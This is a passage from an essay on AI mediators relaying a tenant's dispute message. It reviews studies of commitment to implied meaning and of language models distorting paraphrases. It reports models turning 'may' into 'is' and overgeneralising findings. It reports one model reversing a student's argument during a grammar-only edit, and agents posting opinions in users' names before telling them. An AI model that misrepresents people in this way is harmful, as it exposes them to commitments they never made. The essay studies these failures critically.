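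Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants, whom the researchers had briefly trained and offered a bonus. Their statements did not go through a round of critique. Independent raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. So the 56% is not evidence that the machine represented anyone more faithfully.

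The critiques are more relevant to a mediator. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had another set of people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher, so the critiques must have contained useful information.

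The critiques also led to statements that gave more weight to the minority's opinions. The researchers estimated this weight by using software that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and the first statements gave its opinions a weight of 0.29, in proportion to its size. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because the first draft suited the majority, so people in the minority had the most to criticize, and the machine used their critiques to revise it.

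That is encouraging for the view that people should get to correct a draft. But the weights measure only where a statement falls between two sides, so a statement could be in the right place and still give a reason that nobody in the group holds. A group statement is also different from a relay. The tenant might endorse "January's rent should come down by a third" as common ground, although she thinks it should come down by half. It would be wrong to tell the landlord that she thinks a third is fair.

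If a mediator used the same design for relays, it would write 32 versions of the tenant's position and show her the one its reward model predicts she is most likely to accept. Her acceptance would then be weaker evidence that the version is accurate, because the mediator chose it for how likely she was to accept it.

### Tracing a sentence to its source

Critics of the Habermas Machine have mostly objected to its aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) brings together several of these critics. Volpe argues that steering people towards consensus may conflict with their freedom to speak for themselves. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already contains a theory of what deliberation is for. On Zaghouani's reading, the critics all believe that people must be able to find out how the system used their contributions, and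 to object, as well as endorse a statement.

Zaghouani proposes a design for this that has not yet been tested. The system would link every clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. To check a link, it would rewrite the statement without the contribution and check whether the clause changes. Participants could challenge up to three clauses per round, or five if few others share their views.

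A mediator could also link each statement it relays to the sentence it came from. This would expose inventions better than exaggerations. The mediator would find no sentence to support "She blames you for the boiler", but it could link "She is leaving in June" to her remark about June, and the exaggeration would look well supported.

### Speaking first and correcting later

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, Habermolt, where AI agents represent people who aren't there. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and then joins discussions and submits opinions in the user's name, often without telling them first. Users can afterwards edit or withdraw anything their agent has said. Every week they get an email about one of its recent actions, which another language model has picked out as especially likely to misrepresent them.

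Only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but there is some reason to doubt that the agents had captured what was distinctive about them. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic, although there were only 33 to compare.

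When users correct their agent's notes, the correction affects only what the agent says in future. Its earlier opinions stay the same unless the user finds and changes each one. The site also can't distinguish a user fixing a mistake from one who has changed their mind.

These agents are closer to delegates than to mediators, and misstating someone's opinion on a website usually does less harm than conceding rent on their behalf, so the same approach would be worse for the tenant. If the mediator told the landlord that she accepts owing the rest and only emailed her about it on Friday, he would have had the concession for days before she could object, even if she was one of the few who replied.

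### What a yes is worth

When the tenant approves a restatement, she permits the mediator to send it, and that permission is hard to fault as long as she knows what she is agreeing to. Her approval is also evidence that the restatement is accurate, but weaker evidence than it seems.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in Britain for their opinions on political proposals. Each participant rated their agreement with a proposal, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. One of three AI models then wrote its own paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. In 63% of cases they preferred the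 AI's paragraph to their own, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

Other people then read both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning writers about this tendency didn't make them edit more or like the AI's version less.

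The AI's paragraphs may sometimes have been more accurate than the writers' own. Someone who is quite certain but writes haltingly will seem unsure, and the people who seemed least confident changed most. But accuracy can't fully explain why writers preferred the AI's paragraphs, because they liked more faithful versions less. When the researchers had the model write several versions and picked the one that a trained predictor judged closest to the writer's own stance, the added extremity fell by more than half, and the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 59% to 49%. A mediator that learns from what people approve may therefore learn to exaggerate.

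The tenant has money at stake and would probably read more carefully than someone in an online study, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A mediator can also reduce the distortions by working from the tenant's own sentences, since they were about half as large when the model rewrote a full paragraph as when it had only a rating or a list of reasons.

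The landlord also has something to lose. In a game played with small sums of real money, readers trusted writers with more money when their paragraphs were AI-assisted, especially where the AI had most changed how the writer came across. A tenant may happily approve a flattering restatement that makes the landlord believe her more than he would have if he had read her own words.

People can also miss much larger changes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better answer from pairs of AI answers, then explain their choice. Four times per person, the page secretly showed them the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They missed the switch in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it said Lucifer was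 a planet.

These texts were unfamiliar, and people had little reason to care about them. People do better with their own moral and political attitudes. Earlier experiments that Wu cites found that they noticed a third to a half of the reversals at the time. The tenant knows her plans for June better than people know such texts or even their own attitudes. But changing "may move out" to "is leaving" is a much smaller change than a reversal, so she might miss it.

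Wu's participants couldn't see the two answers together when they explained their choice, so it seems sensible to show the tenant her own message beside the restatement, with the changes marked. This may not be enough, because most of the British writers left the AI's paragraph unchanged even though they had written their own just before seeing it.

Reading the restatement sometimes changes the person's mind, so that it is accurate by the time she approves it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which an AI system offered slanted suggestions while participants wrote about social questions. Their opinions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most didn't notice the bias. Warnings didn't prevent this, and the suggestions changed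 opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

The researchers slanted those suggestions deliberately, but a mediator designed to help the parties settle could easily favour modest demands without anyone intending it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, found that they accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from the ideas it offered. If the mediator asks the tenant, "Would a quarter of the rent be fair?", she may honestly say yes without ever having considered half.

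### How often to ask

The Center for Understanding in Conflict, which invented looping, says in *The Loop of Understanding* that it would be "extremely arduous and even patronizing" to loop everything a party says. It recommends looping when there seems to be a misunderstanding, when the parties disagree, or when someone keeps coming back to a point with feeling. A tenant who has to approve every sentence will probably start pressing "yes" without reading. The checks are then worse than having none, because the landlord has been told that she approved sentences she didn't read.

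It is better for the mediator to ask only about things that could put her at a disadvantage: amounts, dates, concessions, blame, motives, and how sure she is. If it stays close to her words on everything else, it has less to check. The questions should be specific, because it is easy to say yes to "Is this right?" without checking, and open where possible. "How much would you like back?" lets her name the figure, and the mediator can then ask, "Is that the most you'd ask for?"

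The person could also write the important sentence herself. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey in which people tended to disown work they had made with AI if they had only approved its suggestions, and to feel the work was theirs if they had led or rewritten it. If that holds in disputes, a tenant who only pressed "yes" may later say the offer was the mediator's idea, and the landlord will feel cheated.

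Suppose the mediator asks her how much she wants, when the boiler failed and whether to mention June. She types that she wants £200, that it was out from 20 December to 10 January, and that June is none of his business. The mediator shows her this message, and she approves it:

"Your tenant would like £200 of January's rent back. She says the boiler was out from 20 December to 10 January."

The landlord now knows how much "some" is. He also knows that more than half of the three weeks fell in December, because she chose to tell him. He doesn't hear about June, which a mediator who kept to her original words would have passed on.

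## Are people held to what they imply?

The tenant can't complain about a message she wrote and approved. Her first message is harder to judge, because the landlord could infer several things from it that she never stated. A mediator who tells him "She isn't asking for all of January's rent" has hardly changed her position if people hold one another to what they imply as firmly as to what they say. Otherwise, the mediator has made her answerable for something she could have disowned.

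### False statements and false hints

Mazzarella and colleagues ran what they believe were the first experiments on whether people are held to what they imply. In one of their stories, you are a supervisor who needs the office projector, and you ask your team where it is. Adam writes that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Joe writes only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. Both messages mislead you, because someone had misplaced the projector and Louis had used a different one. You then choose whether to give Adam or Joe a demeaning assignment, and which of them you would ask for advice about kindergartens.

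Of the 41 people in the final sample for this comparison, 30 (73%) would rather ask the colleague who had only implied the false claim. In a repeat with 50 people, 35 (70%) chose the same colleague. People showed no clear preference about who should get the demeaning assignment, and in the repeat they split exactly evenly. So a false hint seems to reduce trust in a speaker less than a false statement does, though people may punish it no less. But participants had to choose one colleague, so the results don't show how big the difference in trust is. Someone who thought Joe almost as unreliable as Adam would still pick Joe.

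The people left out of the sample may matter more to a mediator. The researchers also asked whether the hinting speaker had meant the false claim, and they dropped from the analysis the 63 people, of the 104 who saw this comparison, who answered "no" or "I don't know". Meibauer (2023), in *On commitment to untruthful implicatures*, takes the number of people excluded this way as a sign that working out an implicature can be hard. A mediator who told the supervisor "Joe says Louis took the projector" would have attributed to Joe a claim that most readers weren't willing to say he meant.

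Mazzarella and colleagues also compared a speaker who was "sure" with one who wasn't. Of 37 people, 31 preferred to trust the unsure speaker, and 27 gave the confident one the bad assignment. The groups were small, but the results suggest that changing "may move out" to "is leaving" could expose the tenant to more blame than spelling out something she hinted at.

Hall and Mazzarella (2023), in *Pragmatic inference, levels of meaning and speaker accountability*, studied cases between saying something outright and hinting at it. Suppose you want to run a focus group before a deadline. One colleague writes "You have enough time to organize a focus group", another writes "You have time", and a third writes "A focus group is a good idea". The deadline turns out to be tomorrow morning. After exclusions, 126 people each compared two of these colleagues. They preferred to trust the third, who only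 hinted, by 74% to 26% over the one who wrote the full sentence and by 69% to 31% over the one who wrote the short version. They had no clear preference between the full sentence and the short version, so leaving the hearer to fill in a few obvious words didn't protect the speaker.

A second experiment, with 169 people after exclusions, gave the colleagues a motive to deceive. Some sentences make no definite claim until the hearer fills them in, such as "Marie is ready", which leaves open what she is ready for. Others are complete, but the hearer makes them more specific, as when "They got married and had children" suggests that the wedding came first. Only 21% trusted a deceiver who used the incomplete type over one who hinted, while 46% trusted a deceiver who used the complete type over one who hinted. Oddly, 79% preferred a deceiver who stated the whole falsehood to one who used an incomplete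 sentence. Hall and Mazzarella suggest, tentatively, that people suspected the deceiver who used the incomplete sentence of leaving themselves a way out.

"The boiler was out for three weeks" is a complete statement without "all of them in January". Going by these results, people might hold the tenant to "in January" only about as firmly as to a hint, even if she had wanted to mislead the landlord about the dates.

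### Promises that somebody relies on

Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020) came close to the opposite conclusion about promises in *Commitment and communication*. In one of their stories, Ben owes Jack €200. Jack explains that he needs it to pay his rent on Monday, and Ben replies, "Don't worry, I will definitely pay you back," but doesn't pay until Thursday. In a second version, Ben adds "before Monday". In a third, he also says "before Monday", but Jack's rent isn't due until Friday.

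In this first study, 255 people each read one version of this story or a similar one. Stating the deadline did not significantly affect whether they would rely on the speaker in future or whether they thought he had failed to live up to his promise. Removing the hearer's need for the deadline had a large effect on both, although the speaker had broken his word just as plainly.

The second study (294 people) used clearer hints. James accepts an invitation to a lunch where every guest must bring food, saying "Sure, I'll be there!", and turns up with nothing. People were about as unwilling to rely on speakers like him as on those who had broken an explicit promise, but they were less inclined to say he had broken a promise. In the third study (310 people), a man in a comic strip stops his colleague from taking umbrellas, says "I am gonna fetch something", and comes back with one umbrella for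 the two of them. People thought he owed less of an apology than if he had said "two umbrellas", but they were no more willing to rely on him.

Bonalumi and colleagues conclude that people hold speakers to what they meant, especially when both sides know the hearer is relying on it. That may be a little strong, since failing to find a difference doesn't prove there isn't one, and a couple of their comparisons narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also make an exception for institutions such as courts. Samuel Bronston, asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, answered that his company had had one in Zürich for about six months. His answer falsely suggested that he had never had one himself, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that it wasn't perjury.

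Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different kinds of speech. Yuan and Lyu (2022), in *Speech act matters*, tested both assertions and promises. They found that people treated speakers as equally committed to what they said and what they implied for promises, but not for assertions. Hall and Mazzarella object that some of the implied promises were nearly explicit. With "Rest assured", for instance, the listener only has to work out what to be assured of.

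The tenant's remark about the boiler is an assertion, but an offer to settle is more like a promise, because the landlord may plan around it. If promises do work differently from assertions, a mediator who spells out an implied offer puts the tenant at greater risk than one who spells out an implied fact.

### When a denial works

Plausible deniability is a speaker's ability to disown something she conveyed and get away with it. To measure it, researchers gave 387 people stories in which a speaker breaks an implied commitment and, in half of the cases, then denies having made it. In one story a barman tells a colleague, "I'll finish this cocktail and change the keg," and she takes him to mean that he will do them in that order. The order matters a good deal in one version, where a crowd of customers is waiting, and less in another, where there are only a few.

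The experiment also compared two kinds of inference. One kind depends on a particular word, as when "and" suggests "and then" or "some" suggests "not all". The other depends entirely on the situation, as when a parent answers a request for a snack with "Dinner will be ready in 10 minutes."

Denying the commitment reduced blame when the context supported the inference only weakly, and when the inference depended entirely on the situation. It made no difference when the context supported the inference strongly, or when the inference came from a word. Together, the factors the researchers varied explained only about 8% of the variation in blame, and they had no reliable effect on how much people mistrusted the speaker. The two kinds of inference also appeared in different stories, which might explain some of the difference between them.

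If the tenant later asks for the whole of January's rent, it may not help her much to say that she never said "not all", because her word "some" implied it. But if the landlord claimed she had accepted that she owes the rest, she could probably deny it and be believed, because no word in her message suggests it and the situation doesn't require it.

Even if people believe the tenant's denial, they may still blame her. In another pair of experiments, with 507 and 752 people, hearing a denial made people readier to accept that the speaker had meant something else, but it didn't make them blame the speaker less. They blamed speakers more when those speakers had something to gain from misleading the listener. People in disputes nearly always have something to gain, so it's better for the tenant if the mediator never adds anything she would have to deny.

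### Hints that count as lies

Many philosophers hold that you can lie only by saying something you believe to be false, and that a false hint is merely misleading. Ordinary people often disagree. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2021), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, wrote fourteen stories about speakers who say something true to suggest something false. In one, Robert hates the mayor of his town and tells friends he saw him kissing "a woman" in a hotel bar. Robert knew she was the mayor's wife.

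The 185 people who judged these hints gave Robert an average of about 5 on a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant he had lied. The average was clearly above the midpoint in ten of the fourteen stories and clearly below it in only one, where the speaker claimed only to believe something they actually knew. The researchers also asked how far each speaker had committed himself to the false suggestion. Stories that one group of participants rated high on commitment tended to be rated high on lying by another group, with a correlation of 0.87.

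In an earlier and much smaller experiment, the 20 participants didn't count most false hints as lies. That may be because its stories, according to Wiegmann and colleagues, left out the speaker's motive. In the larger experiment, 42% of the participants strongly agreed that one speaker had lied and strongly disagreed that another had, so the difference in judgments isn't simply between strict people and lenient ones.

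All fourteen speakers were trying to make somebody believe something false. A tenant who types "some" without thinking about the rest of the rent isn't trying to mislead anyone. The results are a good reason to hold people to a suggestion they meant to make, but they are little help in deciding whether to hold people to one that occurred only to the listener.

### How much the context supports the hint

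Most of these findings fit together if commitment comes in degrees and depends on how strongly the context supports the inference. Wiegmann and colleagues discuss two well-known cases that show the difference. In the first, Rebecca asks Dennis if he is going to Paul's party, and he says, "I have to work." His reply only answers her question if he means no, so he can hardly deny later that he meant it. In the second, a dying woman asks a doctor how her son is. The doctor knows the son has just been killed, but says, "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine." She will infer that her son is fine now, but a doctor who knew nothing more recent could have given the same answer.

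By the same test, the tenant is firmly committed to the claim that she wants money back because of the boiler. But her message would still make sense if she didn't blame the landlord for the breakdown and didn't mean her mention of June as a threat, so she is committed to the blame and the threat only weakly, if at all.

Meibauer thinks people trust a hinting speaker more for a different reason: speakers are committed to the truth of what they imply, but listeners judge them less harshly because they aren't sure they understood correctly. Mazzarella and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding everyone who doubted what the speaker meant, though people can say "yes" and still have doubts. For a mediator, it hardly matters who is right. If the landlord's uncertainty is all that protects the tenant, a mediator who tells him what she implied removes that protection.

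People do hold one another to strong implicatures, which is a fair argument for relaying them. But those are also the ones the landlord is most likely to work out for himself, if he knows what she was responding to. He would need the mediator's help with the weak ones, and by relaying those, the mediator would commit her to more than her own words did.

### A tentative offer

Deniability has a bad reputation, partly because of the examples people use. In the psychologist Steven Pinker's best-known example, a driver hints to a police officer that they could settle the matter on the spot. A corrupt officer will take the bribe, but an honest one can't easily prove that the driver offered it.

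In a negotiation, the same vagueness can be honest. Suppose the tenant has asked for £400 and would take £300 to end the matter, but doesn't know if the landlord will pay anything. She writes, "I think £400 is fair, but I could be flexible if we sorted this out by Friday."

If he is interested, he can ask how flexible, or hint back that he might manage something smaller by Friday. Both then know that a deal is likely, and neither has named a figure that would be awkward to take back. If he says he owes her nothing, her demand is still £400. If he replies, "So you'll take less", she can answer that she hasn't offered a lower figure and was waiting to hear his. That is true, so unlike the driver, she doesn't have to lie to keep her options open.

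She isn't deceiving him either. He can see that she is hinting, and he can do the same. Without hints they might get stuck. Both would prefer £300 to a long quarrel, but whoever says so first makes a concession and may get nothing in return.

Suppose the mediator tells him, "She'll accept less than £400 if you pay by Friday." A shrewd landlord might have guessed this from her sentence, but he couldn't have been sure. The mediator has turned "could be" into "will", and "flexible", which might have meant paying in instalments, into a lower price. If he refuses, he has learned that £400 isn't her real figure and has given up nothing in return. If he moves money out of his savings to pay on Friday, he has relied on the offer, and reliance mattered most in the experiments by Bonalumi and colleagues. When she then says that she would have come down only if he had made a reasonable offer first,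 she will seem to be breaking a promise.

The mediator can avoid all this by passing on her sentence as she wrote it. If the landlord misses the hint, the mediator can ask her, "Do you want me to tell him you'd take less than £400?" If she says yes, she has made a real offer.

Some hints don't deserve this protection. If she writes "I've spoken to a solicitor", but the solicitor is a cousin who told her to drop the matter, the vagueness serves only to mislead. A mediator who knows this should raise it with her before relaying anything.

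### When someone else reports the hint

In most of these experiments, people judged a speaker after reading the speaker's own words. The landlord judges the tenant after reading the mediator's words, and few studies have tested anything like that. He might hold her to less because he allows that the mediator may have misunderstood her, or to more because a neutral person has told him plainly what she wants. The second seems more likely, but that is a guess.

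Philosophers disagree about what "said" covers. In an example from *Intuitions and the semantics of indirect discourse*, Jill says "Everybody is wearing a hat" and means everybody she can see. The conventional view is that intuition favours counting the report "Jill said that everybody she sees is wearing a hat" as true. Ordinary people can use "said" even more loosely. Participants in the experiments in *Experimental pragmatics and what is said* picked the paraphrase that best reflected what a speaker had said. When an utterance had a single strong implicature, they tended to pick the implicature. So a landlord who reads "She said she'd take less" can't tell whether she stated it or implied it, and a mediator could write that sentence in good faith either way.

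People seem to be stricter about distorted reports of hints than of explicit statements. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, tested straw men in French and found that people accepted them more when they echoed what the opponent had explicitly said than when they echoed something implied. But people can only be this strict if they know what the opponent said, and the landlord may never see the tenant's message.

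Three experiments in *The Verbatim Access Effect* suggest that people are less likely to mistake an implication for what a speaker said when they have the original words. During an unrelated task, participants received feedback that began "I'm not suggesting that you're responding too slowly" and went on to stress the importance of giving the first response that came to mind. The researchers then asked them whether the speaker had said they were too slow. Participants were significantly less likely to say yes if they could read or hear the sentence again, but telling them to think carefully about exactly what the speaker had said made no difference. When asked to recall the sentence, a third had forgotten it, and they typically reported the implication that they were too slow, which the speaker had denied suggesting.

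Those participants had heard the original once, but a landlord who gets only the mediator's version has nothing to check it against. This is another reason to show him the tenant's own sentence, if she agrees. Going by these experiments, showing it to him would help more than warning him not to read too much into the mediator's version.

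## Do language models preserve what people say and imply?

A landlord who sees only the mediator's version is relying on a language model to reword the tenant's message without changing its meaning. Models' paraphrases are fluent and usually look faithful, but small mistakes could cost the tenant money, such as dropping a "may" or presenting a guess as something she said. Researchers have measured several of these mistakes, mostly on scientific and medical texts and often with models that newer ones have since surpassed.

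### From "may" to "is"

In one radiology report, the radiologist noted extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had a small open model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrase the sentence, and the model attributed the space to the disease. The paraphrase dropped the radiologist's uncertainty, so a doctor who relied on it might start treating a disease the radiologist had only suggested. A paraphrase can change "She may move out in June" to "She is leaving in June" in the same way.

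Belem and colleagues use the term "certainty distortion" for a change in how sure a text sounds after a rewording that is meant to keep its meaning. They define it as the rewording's level of certainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the original's. If "may move out" scores 0.5 and a model rewords it as "is leaving," which scores 0.95, the distortion is +0.45. A model's rate of certainty distortion is the share of texts for which this difference isn't zero, so a model that makes 20 of 100 messages firmer and 10 weaker has a rate of 30%.

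How sure a text sounds can't be measured directly, so the researchers compared texts in pairs. They had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each original with its rewording, without labels showing which was which, and rate on a five-point scale which sounded surer. They ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and treated contradictory answers as ties.

They also collected judgments from 129 people on 240 of the pairs. The people often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model's verdicts matched the average human verdict better than a typical individual's did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). That is a decent reason to trust the model's averages over hundreds of texts, but not its verdict on any one sentence. The rate also counts slight shifts, so 50% doesn't mean that "may" became "is" half the time.

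Strangers with nothing at stake can disagree about whether a rewording is firmer than the original, so a tenant and her landlord may honestly disagree about whether "plans to move out" goes further than "may move out".

### How often it happens

The researchers used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, half of which they had chosen for wording such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased all of them. They also rewrote the science for *The New York Times* and simplified the radiology for patients. These are the rates of certainty distortion:

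| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models made texts sound more certain more often than less certain, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often on science texts, and Llama made radiology texts less certain more often than more certain. The imbalance was greatest for tentative sentences. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened between half and three quarters of the least certain sentences but weakened only 20–50% of the most certain ones.

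Genre partly explains the high rates for news. Claude and Gemini wrote like science journalists, with openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". But when Belem and colleagues applied the same test to news stories that people had written about these findings, the rate was only 23.9%. The comparison isn't controlled, since the journalists had other aims and more context. Still, a mediator's tidy summary is also a genre, and a model may have learned to leave hesitation out of it.

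Models did better on radiology than on science. The researchers suggest this is because a model may have encountered a general scientific claim many times in training and can slip into a familiar phrasing, whereas it has no prior information about a particular patient's chest. If that is right, it is mildly encouraging for disputes, because a model has no stock version of this tenant's plans for June. But complaints about broken boilers are common and usually blame the landlord, so a model could still add blame that the tenant did not express.

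Larger models did not reliably do better. When rewriting science as news, Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 55.7%, well below Haiku's, but GPT-5.4's rate was 46.1%, slightly above its nano version's. On radiology paraphrases, the rates for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ranged from 18.6% to 27.4%. Stronger models now exist and may have lower rates, but these results give little reason to expect the problem to disappear just because models get bigger.

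When the models worked on whole documents, the rates fell to 15–25% of claims in academic abstracts and 2–5% of sentences in radiology reports. In the abstracts, the models strengthened claims at least three times as often as they weakened them. Belem and colleagues present these figures as initial evidence because their method matches claims between documents, and they haven't fully checked those matches against human judgment.

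A rate of 2–5% is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers every sentence in a report, including those with no uncertainty to lose. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) examined how three models handled diagnostic uncertainty when they summarized clinical texts or rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, the models left out roughly half, and sometimes two thirds, of the clinical claims the researchers were tracking. They gave the right level of uncertainty for less than half of the claims they kept, and made about two in five definite. When they got the level wrong, they nearly always removed the doubt altogether rather than just reducing it.

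This figure is more useful for the tenant's case because her message has only one "may", which a mediator could drop even if it reworded nearly everything correctly.

None of these texts came from a dispute. The closest may be in work by Nnamdi and colleagues (2026), who call the problem "epistemic erosion" and distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, cites them as showing that models' summaries and rewrites can shift certainty in legal, clinical and scientific texts. Kaliutau's own tests suggest that models asked to check a rewrite often approve it even when a qualifier has changed.

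### Claims that get broader

A model can also overstate a claim by dropping the words that limit it to one occasion, even if the claim sounds no more certain. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined almost 5,000 summaries of scientific papers written by ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and LLaMA. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the conclusions were inaccurate in up to 73% of cases.

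The typical error was a small change in wording, such as turning "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective" (Peters and Chin-Yee, Stuff, 2025). The chatbots were nearly five times as likely as human experts to generalize in this way, and the newer ones tested, such as ChatGPT-4o, tended to be worse. Those models are now old, so the trend may not have continued.

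Changing the past tense to the present can similarly change the meaning of a complaint about a flat. If the tenant says "The flat was cold in January" and the mediator tells the landlord "The flat is cold", he may think she will want money back every winter. He may also send a heating engineer, who finds nothing wrong.

### Telling the model to be careful

Telling a model not to exaggerate can backfire. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* reports that the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested exaggerated particularly badly when specifically told not to.

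Belem and colleagues got better results. They added three instructions to their prompts, one at a time: keep the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and don't change how certain the text is. With all three, the average rate of distortion in science fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The third instruction also removed most of the imbalance between how often the models weakened claims and how often they strengthened them.

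*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4-mini on 4,500 health summaries. Instructions to preserve uncertainty reduced errors of certainty in all three models, and giving the models explanatory material reduced them further. The average summary contained 2.7 uncertain claims with both measures, up from 1.2 with neither, so the models weren't reducing errors by avoiding such claims.

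These results differ from those of Peters and Chin-Yee, perhaps because the instructions were worded differently. A model told to "keep the original's certainty" can check its draft against the original, while "don't exaggerate" only names something to avoid. This is only a guess, since the models and tasks also differed.

Removing the tilt also helps less than it seems to. A mediator that overstates and understates people's positions equally often is fair on average, but a tenant sends only a few messages, so the errors may not cancel out for her. Suppose she writes "I won't take less than £200", the landlord reads "She would prefer at least £200", and he offers £150. Overstating somebody else's demand by the same amount does nothing to correct the error in hers.

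### Rewriting a rewrite

A mediator may reword the same remark several times. It might take notes on what the tenant says, condense the notes when they get long, and write to the landlord from the condensed version. If the landlord then asks his own AI assistant for the gist, the remark has been reworded four times.

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. With scientific findings, most of the distortion occurred in the first round. With radiology, it kept growing, and nearly all of the growth came from sentences becoming firmer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences firmer after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it had made weaker barely changed. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models may have had more left to remove.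 A hesitant tenant's messages could also contain many of these markers.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran much longer chains, of up to 100 rounds. In most of them, a model translated a short English text into another language and back. One text was a news item about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing £50,000 car. With Llama 3.1 8B translating through Thai, the lorry had become a bus by the tenth round. By the hundredth, the story was that a large rock had hit a small car and caused an explosion, and that the car had received $50,000 in compensation.

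The chains used small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and Thai was the hardest language. The same model lost facts far more slowly when translating through French. When the researchers sent texts through four languages and two models in each round, the factual accuracy score fell to about 0.05 out of 1 by the tenth round. Paraphrasing in English without translation also lost facts steadily, and the loss was worse when several models took turns.

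A mediator won't reword a message 100 times, so the early rounds matter more. By the second round of the lorry story, the car was no longer written off but had suffered "damage", and its value had become "up to" £50,000. Both changes would matter in an insurance claim, and neither would make anyone suspicious, as the explosion would.

Mohamed and colleagues found two ways to limit the damage. One was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details. The other was lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. With almost no randomness, the text lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady.

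The second remedy may make certainty distortion worse. When Belem and colleagues removed the randomness, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional errors made claims sound more certain. The two studies used different models and measured different things, but both results could be right. If the likeliest wording is usually the confident one, a model that always picks it will still call the lorry a lorry but drop the "may".

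A mediator could more simply keep the tenant's original message and write every relay from that, even if it also makes summaries for its own use. If it writes from earlier summaries instead, early mistakes are likely to survive, as they do among people. Kaliutau quotes a study of health news in which 81% of stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had overstated it, compared with 18% when the release had not.

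If the mediator must rely on notes, it should write down how sure the tenant was. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) uses invented remarks by fictional colleagues to examine what happens to a speaker's certainty when an AI system compresses its memory. As the title suggests, recording the speaker's stance explicitly helps, and a longer note is no substitute. The note "June: undecided" is shorter than most summaries of her message and harder to misread.

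### When the conclusion changes too

A rewrite can alter more than certainty. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had revised it. The researchers gave the original drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

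One student wrote that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude was supposed to correct only the grammar, but it wrote that America isn't ready "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's reason, so it no longer supports the conclusion. Claude also dropped "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently, a condition the student hadn't mentioned.

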